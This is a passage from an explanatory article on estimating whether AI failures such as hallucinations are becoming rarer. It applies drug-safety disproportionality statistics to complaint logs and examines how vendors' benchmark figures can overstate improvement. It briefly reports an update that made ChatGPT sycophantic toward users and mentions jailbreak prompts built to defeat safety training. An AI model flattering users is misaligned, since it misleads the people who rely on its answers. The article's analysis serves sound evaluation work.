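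Estimating a normal delay between failure and discovery would not work for OpenAI's 19 cases, because there are too few of them and the new framework is too recent. A simpler method is to compare months by counting only cases discovered within a fixed period after the failure, such as 90 days. That requires the dates of both the failure and its discovery for every case, and a 90-day wait before judging the latest month.

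### Two occasions when users and testers were right

Complaints and impressions have nevertheless caught problems that companies' own measurements missed. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirmed the decline and attributed it to three separate bugs in the systems that ran the models. One bug, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

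Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also could not distinguish the first complaints, in early August, from the usual variation in feedback. This is understandable, because a problem that affects few answers adds few complaints. Suppose a service normally gets 100 complaints a week, and a degraded answer is ten times as likely to draw one as a normal answer. If 0.8% of answers are degraded, complaints rise to about 107, which is well within the range that chance produces. If 16% are degraded, they rise to about 244, far outside that range.

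The complaints were not enough to identify the cause, though. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic's staff did not at first connect them with that day's change.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. Many users objected, and three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and that users in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it relied on the positive results over the testers' impressions.

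The GPT-4o case also shows how user ratings can mislead. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. People often like answers that flatter them. When users enjoy a failure, negative ratings could fall because the failure is becoming more common, and a developer could mistake the drop for progress. The people who objected publicly were judging the model's general behaviour, not whether they liked a particular answer.

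These two cases are weak evidence of how often complaints are right. Both companies investigated and found a fault, which gave them a reason to publish a postmortem. They would have been much less likely to publish one if the complaints had turned out to have no cause.

### Sudden changes and slow ones

Complaints are most useful for discovering failures that nobody was looking for. A single report with enough detail to reproduce the problem proves that the failure exists, however likely users are to report it. A single report can also refute a claim that a failure has been eliminated. For example, one verified fake citation from the current version disproves the claim that it no longer invents citations, but doesn't show whether it invents them less often.

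User impressions and complaint counts can also reveal a sudden change, as they did with Claude. A service's users and their habits usually stay much the same over a few days, so a sharp jump in complaints per use probably means that more has gone wrong. Similarly, a sudden fall right after a fix suggests that less is going wrong, provided that the complaint form still works and the earlier complaints weren't driven by a news story that has just faded. If a developer gets 100 complaints a week about one fault, releases a fix and gets 15 the next week, it has good reason to think the fix worked, at least for the errors people notice.

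Complaint counts alone cannot establish a slow decline in a failure rate. If the rate falls by 3% a month, it will be 31% lower after a year. Over that year, changes in who uses the product, how obvious its errors are and how patient people are could lower complaints by as much, even if the model doesn't improve.

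## Comparing shares of reports with disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators face a harder version of the chatbot developer's problem, because they often don't know how many people took a medicine. A database of spontaneous reports has no entries for patients who took it and felt fine. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) points out that it also has no untreated people to compare with. Regulators therefore compare the share of each medicine's reports that mention a given side effect. If nausea accounts for 5% of reports on most medicines but 20% of reports on one, that medicine deserves a closer look, however many people take it.

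*The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) dates the first published attempt at this method to 1992, when Bruno Stricker looked for a link between the antibiotic cefaclor and a reaction called serum sickness. For AI, the method would compare the share of complaints that concern invented citations before and after a new model is released. This requires no usage figures, and the share isn't affected if users become less interested in complaining in general. But the share also depends on the number of other complaints, so it can fall even if the failure hasn't become rarer.

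### The two-by-two table

The analysis starts by sorting reports into four groups.

| | Reports of this problem | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| This product | *a* | *b* |
| Other products | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the problem's share of reports on this product by its share of reports on the others:

> PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

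The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it compares reports of this problem with reports of everything else:

> ROR = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*) = *ad* / *bc*

A value of 1 means that the problem is as prominent for this product as for the others. The usual 95% interval for the ROR, given for example in *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), is:

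> exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]

The smallest of the four counts largely determines the interval's width. If one count is only four, the interval extends at least 2.7-fold in each direction, however large the other counts are.

Analysts commonly flag a product-problem pair when it has at least three reports and the lower end of this interval is above 1. Another common rule requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists both rules and calls the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting", to distinguish it from a risk.

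To study a trend, an analyst can put the new version of a product in the first row and the old version in the second, or do the same with a later and an earlier period. An ROR below 1 then means that the problem makes up a smaller share of reports than before.

### Small counts

Ratios based on a few reports are unstable. If a database implies an expected count of 0.1 reports of a problem with a product, a single report is ten times the expected count. A large database has thousands of such product-problem pairs, and many will have alarmingly high ratios by chance.

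Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that nothing unusual is going on and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. The information component (IC) is a widely used measure of this kind. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, calculates it like this:

> IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)], where expected = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

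An IC of 0 means that the observed count equals the expected one, and each additional point means that the ratio doubles. The added halves pull the ratio towards 1, which is called shrinkage. With one report observed and 0.1 expected, the ratio shrinks from 10 to 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5. With 100 observed and 10 expected, it only shrinks from 10 to 9.6. The study's formula puts the lower end of the IC's 95% interval at about −2.5 in the first case and 2.9 in the second, so only the second would raise a flag.

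Shrinkage protects against chance findings but not against biased reporting. If a newspaper story prompts 100 people to report the same problem, the IC will be high and its interval will be narrow.

### Incorrect output from open models

In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied failures that users reported on the developers' GitHub pages for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, which are open models that people can download and run on their own machines. The researchers searched 5,302 reports filed before 23 April 2025 for words such as "error" and "crash", read the results, and kept 705 confirmed failures. Of these, 431 were crashes, 239 were "incorrect functionality" (mostly garbled, repetitive or otherwise bad text), and 35 were hangs and slowness.

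Yu and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate disproportionality ratios, though they did not calculate any. Incorrect functionality made up about 51 of 245 reports (20.8%) on the original Qwen and 99 of 247 (40.1%) on the newer Qwen2.5.

| | Incorrect functionality | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 99 | 148 | 247 |
| Qwen | 51 | 194 | 245 |

The PRR is 40.1% / 20.8%, or 1.9. The ROR is (99 × 194) / (148 × 51), or 2.5, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 3.8. This is a clear flag under the usual rule for the ROR, because the interval's lower bound is above 1.

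The published counts contradict each other, though. The two models' totals add up to 492, but the paper's overview lists only 449 reports for the whole Qwen family, which includes two other models. The paper reports 146 crashes and 51 cases of incorrect functionality for the original Qwen, which leaves 48 of its reports for hangs and slowness, but the entire dataset has only 35 of those.

How much this matters depends on which number is wrong. If only the original Qwen's total is too high and the 20.8% is right, the ROR barely changes and is still 2.5 with 202 reports, the most that would fit into 449. But if the 245 reports and 146 crashes are right, 99 reports were not crashes. At most 35 of those could be hangs or slowness, so between 64 and 99 concerned incorrect functionality. The ROR would then be between 1.9 and 1.0, and at 1.0 the two versions would not differ. The example is therefore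 better as an illustration of the method than as evidence about Qwen.

Even if the ROR of 2.5 is right, it doesn't show that Qwen2.5 produces more bad output than Qwen did. Each row in the table below lists multipliers from the old model to the new one that would turn the original Qwen's 51 and 194 reports into Qwen2.5's 99 and 148, apart from rounding. All four rows assume that users report other failures as readily as before.

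| Explanation | Use | Incorrect output per use | Other failures per use | Share of incorrect output reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More incorrect output | 0.76 | 2.54 | 1 | 1 |
| Fewer crashes and other failures | 1.94 | 1 | 0.39 | 1 |
| More demanding users | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 2.54 |
| Everything improved, other failures most | 3.88 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that once developers have fixed basic stability problems such as crashes, users get far enough to notice what the model writes. That is plausible. People may also have expected more of a 2024 model than of a 2023 one and complained about output they would once have accepted. In the last row, the failure has become half as common, although its share of reports has nearly doubled.

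Incorrect functionality rose from 14.0% of reports on Llama 2 to 29.4% on Llama 3, while the total number of reports fell by 68%. The published percentages are consistent with 15 of 107 reports for Llama 2 and 10 of 34 for Llama 3. Those counts give a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 2.6 for Llama 3 relative to Llama 2 (interval 1.0 to 6.4), even though the number of reports about incorrect functionality fell by a third.

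Yu and colleagues see the 68% drop as a sign of "significant maturation". It could be, but Llama 3 had also been out for less time when they collected the reports, and they had no figures on how many people used either model.

### When a general decline cancels out

The four-factor equation for reports explains what the ROR can and cannot remove. When both rows describe the same product at different times, exposure appears in every cell of a row and cancels. What remains is:

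> ROR = (change in this failure's rate × change in its reporting) ÷ (change in other failures' rate × change in their reporting)

"Reporting" here means the share of failures that people both notice and report, and rates are per use of the whole product.

If users become less willing to complain by the same proportion for all problems, the two reporting terms are equal and also cancel. Suppose a chatbot's developer gets 200 complaints about invented citations and 800 about other problems in one year, then 50 and 200 the next. The raw count of citation complaints has fallen by 75%, but the ROR is 1. If the only change was that users got tired of reporting, the ROR is correct to show no decline, and the 75% drop in the raw count is misleading.

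However, the ROR would also be 1 if the chatbot had improved and every kind of failure had become 75% rarer. Disproportionality analysis cancels out general improvement as well as general fatigue. It can only show whether one problem has become more or less common relative to the others, and a new model often improves many things at once.

Reports of different problems also rarely decline at the same pace. If users stop reporting minor faults but keep reporting serious ones, as doctors did in the original Weber effect, the share of complaints about wrong page numbers will fall relative to the share about deleted files, even if both failures are as frequent as before. The share about invented citations will also fall if fewer people ask for sources.

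### Publicity for one problem

Publicity about a single problem directly raises its share of reports. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme case in 20.7 million American reports, which it searched for drugs linked to osteonecrosis (the death of bone tissue) outside the jaw. The ROR was 157.9 for tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug whose makers faced mass litigation over bone and kidney injuries. Lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. Among reports from health professionals alone, the ROR was 6.33. It was 6.24 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's, both of which recorded less reporting by lawyers.

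Lawsuits had probably inflated the American figure about 25-fold, so the ratio could collapse once the litigation ends, without any change in the drug.

Qi and colleagues repeated their analysis with one type of reporter, and the same remedy would work for AI. A company could compare complaints from paying business customers with those from the general public. If a failure's share of complaints has fallen only among the public, the decline may be due more to news coverage than to a change in the model.

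### Masking

Conversely, many reports about something else make a problem look less prominent, which pharmacovigilance specialists call masking. In the example below, a chatbot's failure rates, number of users and users' reporting habits stay the same, except that a faulty update in the second year logs people out and prompts 1,000 complaints.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about invented citations | 100 | 100 |
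| Complaints about being logged out | 0 | 1,000 |
| Other complaints | 900 | 900 |
| Share about invented citations | 10% | 5% |

The share has halved. The ROR for the second year against the first is (100 / 1,900) ÷ (100 / 900), or 0.47, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.63. An analyst who looked only at the ratio would report a statistically significant decline in invented citations, even though nothing about them has changed. If the login complaints are excluded, the ROR is 1.

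In drug databases, masking usually comes from other products with many reports of the same problem, which raise the expected count for everything else. Qi and colleagues checked for masking using 34 drugs that have no plausible way of causing osteonecrosis (bone death), such as antihistamines and statins. All 34 had an ROR below 1, and the median was 0.16. A few drugs probably had so many osteonecrosis reports that all others looked safe by comparison, which is more likely than all 34 drugs preventing the condition. When the researchers removed the reports on those few drugs, other drugs' ratios rose about 2.35-fold.

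Masking on this scale may be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites earlier work that found important masking was uncommon in large databases and mainly affected rarely reported events. Masking is a greater risk in a chatbot company's complaint log, because the log covers few products and one outage can fill it. A sensible check is to remove the largest category of complaints and recalculate. If the apparent decline disappears, the removed complaints caused it.

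### Duplicates and changed categories

Duplicate reports can raise or lower a ratio, depending on which problem they describe. Qi and colleagues removed 4.1 million duplicate rows from the American data, about 17% of the total, but missed some because a case that arrives through several channels can get several case numbers. They found that a further 10% were probably duplicates among the reports for which they could calculate how long the reaction took to appear. AI failures that produce funny screenshots probably attract many more duplicate reports than other failures.

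The way reports are categorized matters at least as much. The official dictionary for coding American drug reports has no separate term for osteonecrosis outside the jaw, so Qi and colleagues had to write their own definition. A strict version gave 1,521 cases, a permissive one 33,964, and the version they chose 24,087. Comparing a strict count from one year with a permissive count from the next would show a 22-fold rise that came entirely from the change in definition.

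Companies that use a language model to sort complaints can change their categories by accident, because a new version of the model may file "the link doesn't work" under broken links instead of invented citations. The safest course is to keep the raw text of old complaints and re-sort the complaints from both periods with the same version. Searching for complaints in several ways also helps. The GitHub study's list of search words included "incorrect" and "unexpected" but not "fake" or "made up", so its first search would have missed a complaint that said only that the model had made up a paper.

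### Do the ratios track real risk?

Researchers have compared disproportionality ratios with relative risks from clinical trials and observational studies, which record how many people took each drug. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate to weak. The correlations held only for objective reactions that follow from a drug's known pharmacology and are not linked to the disease it treats. Fusaroli and colleagues add that the published correlations tend to be inflated, especially when the studies don't address reporting biases, and vary greatly between drugs and reactions.

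Some flags turn out to be false. A disproportionate number of reports once linked statins to ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but an FDA investigation and later studies found no increased risk. Reports also seemed to link SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, to acute kidney injury. That flag disappeared when analysts compared the drugs with more suitable alternatives, and later studies suggest that they may protect the kidneys. Both examples come from *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) by Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, who work for the drug company Takeda. They therefore have some interest in playing down alarms, but other research contradicted the flags in both cases.

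Low ratios call for even more caution when the claim is that a failure is becoming rarer. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that the absence of a signal does not show that a drug is safe, and that an unusually low ratio may simply mean that people under-report the reaction. They also advise against using the ratios to compare drugs, because that would require equal reporting rates for all of them. Comparing two versions of a chatbot has the same problem, because the newer version may have different users with different expectations.

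A weak correlation across many drugs can help in deciding what to look at first, but it is little evidence about any one drug. If a problem's ROR falls from 2 to 1, its rate may have halved, stayed the same, or risen while other problems rose faster.

### The READUS-PV guideline

Misreadings of this sort became common once regulators opened their databases to the public and anyone could calculate an ROR within minutes. The number of published analyses began to grow almost exponentially in 2017. Fusaroli and colleagues cite one review in which more than 75% of the analyses lacked details needed to understand or repeat them, such as the comparison group or the threshold for a signal. Another review estimated that more than 66% over-interpreted their results, for instance by claiming a drug caused a reaction or calculating a risk from reports alone.

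The READUS-PV guideline, published in 2024, responds to both problems. Thirty-four experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a checklist of 14 items for papers and four more for abstracts. The title should identify the type of data and the database. The introduction should explain why a disproportionality analysis can add to existing knowledge. The methods should define the cases and the comparison group, justify how the researchers cleaned the data, and say whether anyone read the individual reports. The paper should present all the results, discuss the biases that could explain them, and state whether the data and code are available.

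The checklist covers how researchers write up an analysis, not whether the analysis is sound. Hammad and colleagues object that even a perfectly documented ratio rests on reports with no denominator, and that nobody has yet shown that the guideline reduces false alarms. They are right about the limits of the data, but the guideline still helps readers find the weak points. If a company claims that the share of complaints about invented citations is falling, readers could reasonably ask it for the same details: where the complaints came from, how it removed duplicates, whether the categories changed, what it compared the complaints with, and how many other comparisons it tried.

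### Reports about AI systems

No one appears to have published a PRR, ROR or IC analysis of an AI incident database as of December 2026. The best-known source of data would be the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI that anyone can submit to. MIT runs a tracker that uses a language model to sort these reports by type of harm, and acknowledges that voluntary reporting leads to some sampling bias. TIME reported on a plan to use techniques from disease surveillance to help interpret the database. Many of the database's entries come from news stories, so a ratio calculated from its mix of incidents would largely measure what journalists find interesting.

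The most similar work is *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to detect whether a system, such as an algorithm that decides on loans, harms some groups of people more than others. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system, so unlike disproportionality analysis, it requires data on who was exposed. Dai and colleagues tested it on mortgage decisions and vaccine reports, and explicitly left out catalogues of AI accidents.

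Dai and colleagues also show what one must assume to infer risk from reports. Suppose a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and the group files at most *b* times as many reports per actual harm as the average. Then its risk is at least β / *b* times the average. For example, if a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users and it over-reports by at most 25%, its risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

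The same algebra works for a suspected decline. Suppose a new version of a chatbot handles 40% of requests for sources but accounts for only 20% of complaints about invented citations, half its share of requests. If its users file at least 80% as many complaints per failure as the average user, its failure rate is at most 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63%, of the average. If they file only half as many, the difference in reporting could explain the whole gap. Estimating how readily each group complains requires data other than the complaints.

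### Choosing what to investigate

Disproportionality analysis is most useful to an AI developer for deciding which failures to investigate first. Suppose a company sorts complaints into 40 categories and calculates the ratio of each category's share this month to its share over the previous quarter. Even if nothing has changed, the 95% interval for this ratio will be entirely above 1 for about one category a month. Staff should read the complaints in each flagged category, remove duplicates and try to reproduce the failure. This takes little effort and can reveal a new problem while total complaints are still flat or falling.

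A ratio well below 1 is also worth investigating. The cause may be a fix that worked, a broken complaint form, a change in how the company sorts complaints, or a surge in complaints about something else. A low ratio can't prove that the failure has become rarer, because that requires a count of failures in a known amount of use, which no table of complaints contains.

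## Checking the figures a vendor publishes

The companies that develop AI models hold their users' conversations, and they can run an old model and a new one on the same prompts and count how often each fails. The resulting figures are much better evidence than a complaint log, but they often apply to narrower conditions than the headline suggests.

Two claims that OpenAI made in 2026 show what to check. In March, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reported that an update to ChatGPT's most-used model reduced hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. On prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, the hallucination rate fell by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it fell by 22.5% with web search and 9.6% without. In May, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported that the next version made 52.5% fewer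 hallucinated claims than GPT‑5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations.

Neither announcement includes an absolute failure rate, the number of prompts, a margin of error, or a description of who or what judged the answers. In March OpenAI also didn't name the baseline, referring only to "prior models". VentureBeat nevertheless gave the baseline as the model's predecessor, and reported a reduction of "up to 26.8%" without mentioning the 9.6%.

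Readers can't tell how much a percentage fall matters without an absolute rate. A 52.5% fall could take false claims from 40% of the total to 19%, or from 0.4% to 0.19%. In the first case, someone who relies on 100 claims would see 21 fewer false ones. In the second, they would have to rely on nearly 500 claims to see one fewer.

The 52.5% figure may also be more precise than the test can support. If GPT-5.3 Instant made 200 false claims and GPT-5.5 Instant made 95, the fall would be 52.5%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 63%. That interval assumes that false claims are independent, but they tend to cluster in the same answer, which would widen it.

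The unit also matters. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter than before. If they contain a fifth fewer claims and the 52.5% reduction is in the number of false claims rather than their share, each claim is only 41% less likely to be false.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contain an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, makes more claims per answer, so each answer has more chances to contain an error. Read literally, the 23% is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a 23% increase on anything higher would exceed 100%. OpenAI may have meant that each claim was 23% less likely to be false. On that reading, if GPT-5.4 made eight claims per answer, each 20% likely to be false, an answer would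 have an 83% chance of containing an error. If GPT-5.5 made ten, each 15.4% likely to be false, the chance would still be 81%.

Outsiders have little time to check such a comparison. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.3 Instant three months after replacing it, and until then only paying users could select it.

### Figures that changed within a day

Absolute rates are more useful, but readers also need details of the test. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The first copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from later that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures.

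The relative fall went from 66% to 79% and back to 66%. When it rose to 79%, the gap between the models shrank from 8 percentage points to 7.4. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Noise of that size would not erase a gap of eight points, but it would make it very hard to tell whether the next model had improved on 4.2%, because even halving that figure would change it by only about two points.

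Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card for Astra didn't include the number of test items. If there were 500 items, each scored as a pass or a fail, a rate of 4.2% would have a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 6.3%. With 5,000 items, the interval would be about 3.7% to 4.8%.

The launch post also said that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the settings that control how long the model reasons. Picking the best of several noisy results makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5% at all five of its settings, and the developer tests each one on 500 items. If chance affects the settings independently, the lowest of the five measured rates will be about 3.9% on average. The software around a model can change its score far more than this. On ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, Astra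 scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard one.

### Tests built from hard cases

OpenAI measures many safety failures on its Production Benchmarks, which it built from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", and in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant it repeats the point about hard cases.

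A model's failure rate on a benchmark can be more than 300 times its estimated rate in ordinary conversations. GPT-5.5 gave a disallowed response 17.8% of the time on the harassment benchmark. From a sample of ordinary conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's responses would break the harassment policy, before any other safeguards.

A benchmark and an estimate from ordinary traffic can even move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5, failures on the harassment benchmark fell from 21.0% to 17.8%. The estimate for ordinary traffic rose from 0.047% for GPT-5.4 Thinking in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) to 0.056% for GPT-5.5 a month later. Neither result proves that harassment became rarer or more common. The two traffic estimates used traffic from different periods, and OpenAI calls the method experimental.

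A set of hard prompts can reveal a serious regression with much less testing than a random sample. At a failure rate of 0.056%, a random sample of 10,000 responses would contain only five or six failures, far too few to compare two models. However, it is a mistake to treat a percentage fall on the hard prompts as the fall that ordinary users will experience.

Conversations that users flag for factual errors are also hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in production. Like complaints, flagged conversations leave out errors that users rarely notice, such as invented coauthors.

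### An improvement created by choosing the prompts

Choosing prompts because the old model failed on them can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't changed at all.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so suppose the old model fails on prompt *i* with probability *pᵢ* each time. The developer runs every prompt once and keeps those that failed. Some of these are prompts that the model nearly always gets wrong, and others are prompts where it was unlucky. If the developer runs the same model again on the prompts it kept, the expected share of failures is:

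> Σ*pᵢ*² / Σ*pᵢ* = E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

The denominator is the expected number of prompts that fail the first time, and the numerator is the expected number that fail both times.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts, of which 900 have a 2% chance of failure and 100 have a 50% chance. On average, the first run produces 18 failures among the easy prompts and 50 among the hard ones, or 68 in total. If the developer reruns only those 68 on the same model, about 25 fail again, nearly all of them hard ones. The failure rate on those prompts drops from 100% to 37%, which looks like a 63% improvement, even though the model's failure rate on the full set is still 6.8%.

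Running the old model again on the chosen prompts, instead of counting its original failures, removes this error. Both the old model and an identical "new" one would then score 37%, and the comparison would correctly show no improvement.

A bias remains if the new model has different weaknesses, because the old model's failures chose the prompts. Let *qᵢ* be the new model's chance of failure on prompt *i*. On the chosen prompts, the expected failure rates are:

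> old model: E[*p*²] / E[*p*]
>
> new model: E[*pq*] / E[*p*]

Suppose the new model also has a 50% chance of failure on 100 of the 1,000 prompts and 2% on the rest, but its 100 hard prompts are different. Both models fail 6.8% of the time overall. Of the 68 prompts that the old model failed, 50 are easy for the new model, 2 are hard for it, and the other 16 are easy for both. The new model fails on about 2.3 of the 68, or 3.4%, while the old model fails on 37% of them when run again. That looks like a 91% improvement, although neither model is better.

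This example is extreme, since a model and its successor usually share many weaknesses, and the more they share, the smaller the bias. OpenAI acknowledges this bias in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It expected the older models to do worse on a fixed set of these prompts because attackers had written them to defeat earlier models.

The size of the bias in the flagged conversations depends on which model gave the flagged answers. A comparison between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant would be fairly even-handed if those answers all came from GPT-5.2 Instant, but biased against GPT-5.3 Instant if they came from that model.

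A developer can test for this bias by reversing the procedure. After the new model has been in use for a while, the developer can collect its failures and run both models on them. In the example, the old model would now look 91% better. If a new model still does better than the old one on the new model's own failures, the improvement is almost certainly real.

### Why successive falls can't be multiplied

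OpenAI's March and May announcements contain too little information to combine their reductions in false claims, 26.8% and 52.5%, into one figure. Multiplying the remaining shares gives 0.732 × 0.475 = 0.35, a fall of 65% over two releases. That calculation is valid only if GPT-5.3 Instant was the new model in the first comparison and the old one in the second, and if both tests used the same prompts, settings and judge. Only the first of these conditions is clear from the announcements. The 26.8% is for answers with web search, for instance, while OpenAI doesn't give the search setting for the 52.5%.

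If a developer tests successive versions of a model on different prompts, combining the published reductions can overstate the total improvement, even when each figure is accurate. Suppose a model gets 10% of medical questions and 10% of legal questions wrong. The second version halves only the medical error rate, and the third halves only the legal one. If the developer tests the second version on medical questions and the third on legal ones, it can accurately report a 50% fall each time. Compounding the two falls gives 75%, but the error rate in each subject has fallen by only 50%.

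Choosing fresh failures for each release makes this much worse. With the 1,000 prompts from the earlier example, a developer that never reran the old model would measure a 63% improvement at every release. After three releases, an unchanged model would seem to fail 95% less often.

Comparing figures from different documents can make an improvement look like a decline. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% on HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 realistic health conversations. In April, it reported a score of 58.4 for GPT-5.5, before adjusting for the length of its answers. OpenAI had changed its implementation of the test in between, and GPT-5.4 scored only 55.7 on the new version. GPT-5.5 had therefore improved by almost three points, even though its score was about four points lower than the one published for GPT-5.4 in March.

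OpenAI advises against comparing its latest safety scores with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Vendors can solve this by running every model in the comparison on the latest version of the test. A company that wants to claim a decline over three releases should therefore publish the oldest model's result on the newest prompts.

### How independent figures can seem to contradict a vendor's

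*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an April 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5.5 had a "hallucination rate" of 85.53% on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36.18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 49.87%. The GPT-5.5 figure does not mean that 86% of what the model wrote was false.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate differently. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models can't use the web or other tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Then:

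> hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
>
> Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't fully correct, so it mainly measures guessing. The index does count correct answers, and subtracts a point for each wrong one.

Readers can use any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and index to calculate the third and the share of all questions a model got wrong. The table combines figures from Jackson and colleagues, the DeepLearning.AI article and different editions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Calculated values are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

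| Model | Fully correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 56% | 38% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, but the share of questions answered wrongly fell by about a quarter. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, so although it guessed on a slightly larger share of the remaining questions, there were fewer of them.

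A vendor's claim of far fewer hallucinations can be true of a model with a very high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Suppose a chatbot answers 96% of its users' everyday questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 86% of the rest. It is wrong 3.4% of the time. If its successor answers 98% correctly and still gives a wrong answer to 86% of the rest, it is wrong 1.7% of the time. The overall error rate has halved, but the 86%, which is the kind of rate AA-Omniscience measures, hasn't changed. OpenAI's 52.5% and the 85.53% are also for different models. OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5.5 Instant, and the 85.53% is for GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting.

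The AA-Omniscience rate is probably the more useful warning for someone who asks obscure questions without web search, but it's a poor guide to how many errors an ordinary user will see. A model that knows very little can also score well on it. In one edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost everything it didn't know.

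Newer scores support the claim that wrong answers are becoming less common on this test. GPT-5.5 had an index of 20 in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44. In an autumn edition from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. When Astra led, it was not among the three most accurate entries, so its accuracy was at most about 65%. With an index of 44, it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly, compared with 37% or 38% for GPT-5.5. This is independent evidence of a substantial improvement, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

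AA-Omniscience has some of the same weaknesses as vendors' tests. Its creators tried the questions on leading models of the time and kept a set that was difficult for those models, which probably favours later models somewhat. Its scores can also change after publication. Fable 5.1's index went from 43 in one edition to 46 in a later one.

### A different failure that became more common

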